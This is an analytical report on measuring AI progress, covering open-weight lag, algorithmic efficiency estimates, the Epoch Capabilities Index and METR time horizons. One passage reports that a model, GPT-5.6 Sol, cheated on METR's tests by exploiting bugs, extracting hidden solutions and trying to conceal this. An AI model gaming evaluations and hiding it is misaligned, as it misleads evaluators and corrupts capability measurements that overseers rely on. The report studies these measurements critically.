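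Cheap access also depends on how soon a capability appears in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI compared these with closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last date when no closed model was clearly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three in Epoch AI's earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025.

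Four months is a low estimate of the lag. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the model has to score higher on the index itself, the estimate rises to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, which suggests a lag closer to seven months.

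Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. On cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. These figures exclude models that companies have built but not released, so the lag behind the best existing closed models is probably greater.

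### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers infer efficiency gains by comparing the training compute of models that reach the same performance. In Epoch AI's records, GPT-4 (March 2023) used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 126 on the Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) scored 133 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute. That is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year over 21 months, and the true gain was larger because DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher.

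A single pair of models proves little, so studies either fit lines through many such comparisons or use a statistical model. In a simple version of the latter, a tenfold increase in compute adds a points to a model's score, and a year of better software adds b points. The yearly gain in efficiency is then:

efficiency gain = 10^(b ÷ a)

Compute and software have improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A modest error in the estimated effect of compute can greatly change the estimated gain in software efficiency. Suppose scores rise by 14 points a year while compute grows fivefold, or 0.7 factors of ten. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points (a = 10), compute accounts for 7 of the 14 points and software for the other 7, which makes the efficiency gain 5-fold. If a is 15, the gain is only 1.7-fold, and if a is 5, it is 126-fold.

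The published estimates vary accordingly. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the usual reference, covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put many benchmarks on one scale and studied the best models of each period. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. It also includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

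| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 3-fold | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6-fold | Benchmark scores of frontier models to late 2025 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Models that matched earlier ones with the least compute, 2023–2025 |

MIRI's figures measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is achievable and can copy published methods. It can also train its model on the output of a stronger one (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. A developer trying to build the most capable model yet has no stronger model to learn from, so a catch-up rate is a poor guide to how fast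 the frontier will advance.

Both ends of MIRI's range come from the same data, to which MIRI fitted one line for each level of capability. The median line gives 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment gives 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Anson Ho, who worked on both of the lower estimates, is skeptical of all such numbers. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he says one of his papers wrongly assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could cut the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. But the estimates also don't fully capture gains in post-training, where companies have recently made rapid progress. Ho guesses that the rate is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold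 to 50-fold.

Prices offer a partly independent check on estimates of algorithmic efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an analysis that found a gain of about 3-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The analysis used only open-weight models, because any company can offer them and competition keeps their prices near cost.

Researchers also dispute what the gains consist of. Earlier work implied that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested key innovations on small models and surveyed the literature for others, but could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. They then found that some innovations help more as training runs grow. Replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer used in today's language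 models reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. They had to extrapolate from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³ FLOP, so the size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain.

If they are right, much of what forecasters count as better algorithms comes from larger training runs, and efficiency would improve more slowly if compute grew more slowly. Models like Cotra's treat the two rates as independent, so they would overstate the growth of effective compute once spending levels off.

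Better training data may explain much of the rest. Developers now filter their data heavily and generate some of it with other models. Ho thinks data quality explains the past year's progress better than scale does, because models improved even though training compute hardly grew.

### GPT-5 and the closed models of 2026

The most capable models are not always those trained with the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about three times its estimate for GPT-4, which was released 29 months earlier. If compute had grown fivefold a year, GPT-5 would have used nearly 50 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower on the Capabilities Index (147, compared with 150 for GPT-5).

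GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better post-training. It gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could produce equal performance. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more time, data and experiments, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors.

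A count of operations in the final training run also leaves out most of what a company spends on research. OpenAI's compute for research and development cost about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have needed more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It is also unclear how to count the compute a large model uses to generate training data for a smaller one. The count excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions, even though reasoning for longer can improve its answers. Epoch AI's records list the same training compute for GPT-5 at medium and high effort.

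Epoch AI's records for 2026 contain almost no training compute estimates for closed models. The table behind its May 2026 analysis of open-weight models gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, but the table omits that figure and marks the confidence as "unknown". In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there is no public estimate of its training compute, so nobody outside the company can check the prediction.

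Data on chips still puts an upper limit on how much computing power companies could have used to train a model. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Running it all for 90 days at 40% utilization would give 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about nine times the estimate for Grok 4. If training compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4's release, it would have reached that amount in late November 2026. A developer could therefore have kept up with the trend, but only by devoting a site of that size to one model for three months.

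Epoch AI says its trends appear set to continue through 2030, although two of its researchers, Yafah Edelman and Ho, argued in September 2025 that longer lead times would slow the growth of compute. Epoch AI's data on planned sites fits a slowdown better. Meta's Hyperion data center should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A training run that kept up fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would by then need about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or all of Hyperion for about seven months. To stay on the trend, developers would have to train for longer, link several sites or rely more on low-precision arithmetic.

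## The Epoch Capabilities Index and other combined benchmark scores

Developers no longer publish enough information for outsiders to estimate how much computation went into the newest closed models, so test scores are now the main public evidence of how capable those models are. No single test stays useful for long because, according to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

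When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI claimed 98% for its new model in the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, rounding up from 97.6%. OpenAI's table, which Vellum reproduces, gives 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. The test could still rank these three models, but it has almost no room left to show that a later model is better than Astra.

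The 2025 and 2026 scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems between the two, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right in 2025, leaving them out would have raised the score only from 5% to about 9%.

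A test that is too hard is equally uninformative. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both have scored zero on FrontierMath, although the second was far more capable. Models released several years apart may therefore have no useful test in common.

### How the index joins different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI based it on research by Ho and colleagues, which Google DeepMind funded, but describes the index itself as an independent product. Ho and colleagues started with 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

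The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its score on the index, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. If the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope, α, describes how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. To work backward from a score p to the gap between model and benchmark, rearrange the formula:

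C − D = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ α

Suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, each have a slope of 0.1, and Easy has a difficulty of 130. Model X scores 73% on Easy. Since ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) is about 1, X is 10 points above Easy, at 140. X scores 27% on Hard, which puts Hard 10 points above X, at 150. Model Y has taken only Hard and scores 73%, so Y is at 160. The formula predicts that Y would score about 95% on Easy.

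An older model that took only Easy and scored 50% would be at 130. Y would then be 30 points ahead of it, although the two have no test in common. The comparison depends entirely on X, which took both tests. If X were unusually bad at the kind of problem in Hard, Hard would look more difficult than it is, and Y more capable. Epoch AI reduces this risk by using many overlapping models, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

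Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities. It looks for all the combinations of values that would make the observed scores plausible, allowing some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and publishes each model's average capability across those combinations with a 90% interval. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a steady rise in the index over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

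Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems, with ARC-AGI, which uses abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same progress on the index would therefore look more sudden on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

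### What a point is worth

The index has no natural unit or zero. The formula would predict the same scores if Epoch AI doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, or if it added 1,000 to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore chose a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is one-twentieth of the gap between those two models. The original scale put them at 1.81 and 2.65, a gap of 0.84.

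Saying that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore meaningless. Epoch AI fixed the scores of these two models as reference points, so they have no margin of error. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

No score on the index corresponds to AGI, and the index had no human baseline when Epoch AI launched it. Ho and colleagues tried to give the scale a practical meaning by comparing it with METR's time horizons, and found that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. That link makes the index easier to interpret, but it also means that a forecaster who cites both measures is using partly overlapping evidence.

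### The acceleration of 2024

These are some of the models that set a record on the index, from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
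| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in that data, which predates GPT-6 Astra. The interval around its score is more than six points wide, equal to nearly half a year's progress at the recent rate. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the newest models well. The index avoids saturation only as long as people keep writing harder tests, though Epoch AI called it "saturation-proof" at its launch.

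Epoch AI has measured the trend in two ways. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares progress before and after April 2024, when it dates the change. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and 15 afterward, according to Epoch AI's summary. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up that year. The September 2026 analysis instead separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from earlier ones. It finds gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for the others.

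The second method also shows a one-off jump. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models on September 12, 2024, the line for reasoning models started nearly five points above the line for other models. At the older rate, gaining five points would have taken about nine months. If the reasoning line continues, a record-setting model released in early December 2026 would score about 169, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175.

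To distinguish a real change of pace from the normal scatter of model releases, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, used a computer to choose the date of the bend, and compared the slopes. They counted an acceleration if the second slope was more than twice the first. On simulated data, this method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. On the real data, it placed the bend in April 2024 and found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast, just short of the threshold.

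With so many false alarms, that result would be weak evidence by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test. It fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date, to the early part of the record. It checked how well each predicted the following months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. On three of the four capability measures tested, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, generally predicted best. Several curves with steadily increasing growth did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress changed pace once or is still speeding up.

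The size of the acceleration depends heavily on a few early models. Epoch AI at first left out models from before 2023 because it had so few scores for them that the estimates could mislead. It later extended the record back to December 2021 to study the trend, with a warning about the uncertainty. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15 months later, the index rose by 3.8 points, or 3 a year. But GPT-4's score is also uncertain, and the rate could range from about 7 points a year if its true score is at the bottom of its interval to zero if it is at the top. All of these rates are well below 14 points a year, so it seems fairly safe to say that progress accelerated, but the "twice as fast" estimate deserves little weight.

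The choice of breakpoint matters even more when the suspected acceleration is recent. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the index became 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on which model is the breakpoint.

### Did the models change or the tests?

The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for recently. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change. The other three measures, which did accelerate, rely mostly on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model practices on problems and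 developers reward its successes. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

Critics of the index argue that some of the apparent acceleration could come from the tests. People write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. Since 2024, many new tests have covered mathematics, coding and problems with many steps, which reasoning models are good at. Adding these tests shifts what the index counts as "capability" toward the newer models' strengths. The newer tests also separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of tests released before 2024. METR's tasks may have a similar flaw, in which case the agreement between METR's results and the ECI is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it appears.

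WeirdML's straight line fits this explanation about as well as it fits Epoch AI's. One could reply that difficult real-world work also demands more reasoning than easy work, so an index that gives reasoning more weight at the top may be measuring what people care about. To measure how much of the acceleration comes from the tests, researchers would have to run a fixed set of varied, difficult tests on models from both periods, but most of the older models would score close to zero.

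A second criticism is that the size of the gaps between models' scores on the index depends on the curve the formula assumes. On any given benchmark, the formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%, because it uses the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark and varies only its position and steepness. Other curves can fit the benchmark scores about as well, and switching to one of them mostly changes the small gaps between neighboring models while preserving the overall pattern. But if each benchmark could have a curve of any rising shape, the benchmark scores would show only which models are better, not by how much.

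The claim that AI improved as much between 2024 and 2025 as in the two years before depends on the spacing between scores on the index, as does any forecast that extends the trend line to 2030. The spacing doesn't affect the claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.

The weighting is also partly accidental. Ho and colleagues note that if someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, the index would in effect count it twice.

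### More than one ability

Ho and colleagues chose to describe each model with a single number for simplicity, knowing that it couldn't describe a model completely. The number still predicts benchmark scores fairly well, but its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index score implied on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

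Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for patterns across the whole set of benchmarks with principal component analysis, a method that finds the few combinations of scores that explain most of the differences between models. He found that two combinations were enough. The first was close to the general capability that the index measures. The second picked out models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, and Burnham called it "Claudiness" after the Claude models, which fit that description best. A model could therefore move up the index by improving at mathematics without getting better at writing software, which is decisive in several AGI forecasts.

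Other researchers have extended the index to measure four abilities, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. They also added human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. One scale can't sensibly rank both people and models because their strengths are so different. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on the science questions and struggle with the puzzles.

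On the scientific axis, the best models had passed every human group by August 2026. Every model since 2023 had scored above the humans, but these tests reward wide factual knowledge more than research ability. On long practical tasks, the best models were about level with skilled generalists. On puzzles, they had probably overtaken average people but not experts, and the researchers' trend line reaches the level of the top human performers in mid-2028.

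These dates are fragile because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Their calculations did not settle on one answer until they assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill and that each new model in a family tends to be better than the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved the dates by months or years. In those runs, the best models were still worse than the average person at puzzles. Separate axes describe what AI can do more usefully than one index, but each axis is based on less data.

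### Artificial Analysis and the Stanford AI Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. It revises the tests from time to time, so scores from different versions are not comparable. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces scores from version 4.1.1, which were 61.2 for Astra, 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 60.9 for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 53, the same as Fable 5.1 and six points more than Sol.

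Subtracting a fixed number from the old scores wouldn't make them match the new ones. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points to 6, and Fable 5.1's lead over Astra disappeared. A reader who compared Sol's old score of 60.9 with Astra's new score of 53 would conclude that OpenAI's newer model was much worse. Epoch AI avoids this problem by recalculating every model's score on the same scale when it adds results. Scores still change slightly, as when Gemini 3 Pro's went from 154.0 in an earlier edition to 153.1 in September.

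The Artificial Analysis index is more useful for choosing a model than for measuring a trend. The company reports what each model costs to run, which the ECI doesn't include. GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 at $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. The company's page on the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores from 43 at the lowest reasoning effort to 57 at the highest. The single score quoted for a model is usually the one it gets when cost hardly matters.

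The Stanford AI Index is an annual report that compiles other people's data on AI research, test results, investment, regulation and public opinion, including Epoch AI's figures on training compute. Despite its name, it doesn't produce a single score. Its 2025 edition reported that AI systems went from solving 4.4% of the problems in SWE-bench in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. The 71.7% figure came from OpenAI's announcement of o3, which the public couldn't yet use. The report is a convenient record of what was known at the end of each year, but a forecaster who cites it alongside Epoch AI or a company's own results may be counting the same measurement twice.

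## METR's time horizons

METR measures its time horizons in hours of human work, which makes them easier to interpret than points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, and split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, private philanthropies provide most of its money, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help with testing. Investors as well as researchers now study its chart for signs that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down.

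### From a set of tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. No existing test suited both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and the models of 2025, so METR's original study combined three sets of tasks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest set had 66 small steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

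METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes people about 45 minutes.

The model gets the same instructions and makes six attempts at each task, using software that lets it run commands. METR checks the runs for cheating and changes the scores where necessary. It then fits a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

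chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs, s is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Setting the chance to 80% and rearranging gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1 ÷ s)

Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of four hours, but the first has a curve with a steepness of 1 and the second 0.6. The first model's 80% horizon is one hour, while the second's is only 24 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a shallow curve like the second model's. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but 27 minutes at 80%, no better than some older models.

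METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and that models usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon is often misread as the length of time a model can work alone. A model with a two-hour horizon can also have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks must also be coherent units of work, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task.

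### The series since GPT-4

These are METR's 50% horizons for some of the leading models. The first five come from METR (2026), which introduced the current version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | Before |
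| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | – | After |

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following scattered data too closely. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, including the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had first put at 14.5 hours. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so the correction matters much less than the width of the intervals. But anyone who combines the January table with later figures will slightly underestimate recent growth.

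### How fast the horizon doubles

According to METR's January report, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In April, Kokotajlo adopted an estimate of four months for the doubling time, which lies between the last two figures.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, though the two estimates used mostly the same models. Its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

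Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a work month, about 167 hours, would require a 13.9-fold increase, or log₂(13.9) ≈ 3.8 doublings, so the date it is reached depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Work-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | April 2028 |

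METR rounds its long-run doubling time of 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. Using 196 days gives a date of February 2028.

The starting point is just as uncertain. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would reach one work month in October 2027 from the bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's interval (5.3 hours), or in July 2026, which has already passed, from the top (66 hours).

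In March 2025, METR found that exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant, fitted its data much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the January data, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, which companies could scale up quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power.

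### Why the test stopped working

A horizon estimate needs tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026, METR had too few tasks that models couldn't do. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated.

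Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. Its score was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the estimate was a statistical accident. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it labeled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

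OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested. It exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, then tried to conceal this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR presumably got the low figure by counting those runs as failures and the high one by counting them as successes.

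The two figures differ by a factor of 24, which is about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Plotted on the chart, the lower figure would have shown progress stalling and the higher one would have shown it accelerating sharply. METR considered neither reliable, but still concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones and would not allow fully automated AI research, so it evidently relied on more than the horizon.

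### The report of November 2026

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on November 20, 2026, two weeks after its study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic. The new paper evaluated public models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research, and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is presumably the 50% horizon. If a work week is 40 hours and the horizon was that long when Astra was released in September, it would reach a work month around April 2027. That is close to the May 2027 date calculated from Claude Opus 4.6, so the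 slowdown that the outside analysis expected had not appeared by November.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted in Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The new figure, a work week, is right at that upper limit. She had assumed that the horizon would double slightly faster than its long-run average rate, but it doubled much faster.

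The models did worse when success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another test, the models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

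These results fit the way companies train their models. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but it is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Adding longer tasks therefore fixes only part of the problem. Many of the new task lengths are again estimates, and a work-week horizon on tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence of how well models do on tasks without them.

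METR has also tried measuring in money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget below which an AI can achieve a given improvement more cheaply than a person, and above which the person is cheaper. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed.

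METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run and found expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. This measure has no pass mark, so it can't saturate in the same way. But the human cost is very uncertain, and the estimates cover a single, already highly optimized task.

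### Horizons on companies' own research tasks

Critics accepted that the horizon was growing but doubted that much could be inferred from it about ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He also stresses that the tasks differ from real jobs in several ways that METR itself had listed. They don't involve cooperating or competing with anyone, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom punish a mistake.

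METR agrees with much of this. It compares its testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's context, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Witkin goes further than METR and overstates the case by arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because a test can exaggerate what models do at work and still track how fast they improve.

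*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, offers a more direct check using internal data from OpenAI and Google on how often their AI agents complete real research tasks. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible tasks or broken tools.

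Naam also estimated the same models' benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The estimates were roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its figure, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its figure. He concludes that charts based on benchmarks are badly misleading about what AI can do now. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts.

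Part of the gap arises because the two sources base their times on different people. METR estimated that an expert in a particular field might finish some of its tasks up to ten times faster than its testers did. OpenAI's estimates presumably describe people who know its systems well. If this difference explains a full factor of ten, the remaining gap at OpenAI is about threefold. Naam knows about this adjustment but considers the gap too large for it to explain. His benchmark figures are also extrapolations. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 12 times the OpenAI figure, but the two figures are for different companies' models and different months.

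The claim about growth matters more for forecasts. A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, which would take 20 months at a doubling time of four months, but if the gap keeps growing, real work may never follow the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives enough data for a rough test:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
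| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Suppose a typical task in the first group takes 2.8 hours and one in the second takes 5.7. Drawing METR's kind of curve through the two points for each month gives these horizons:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

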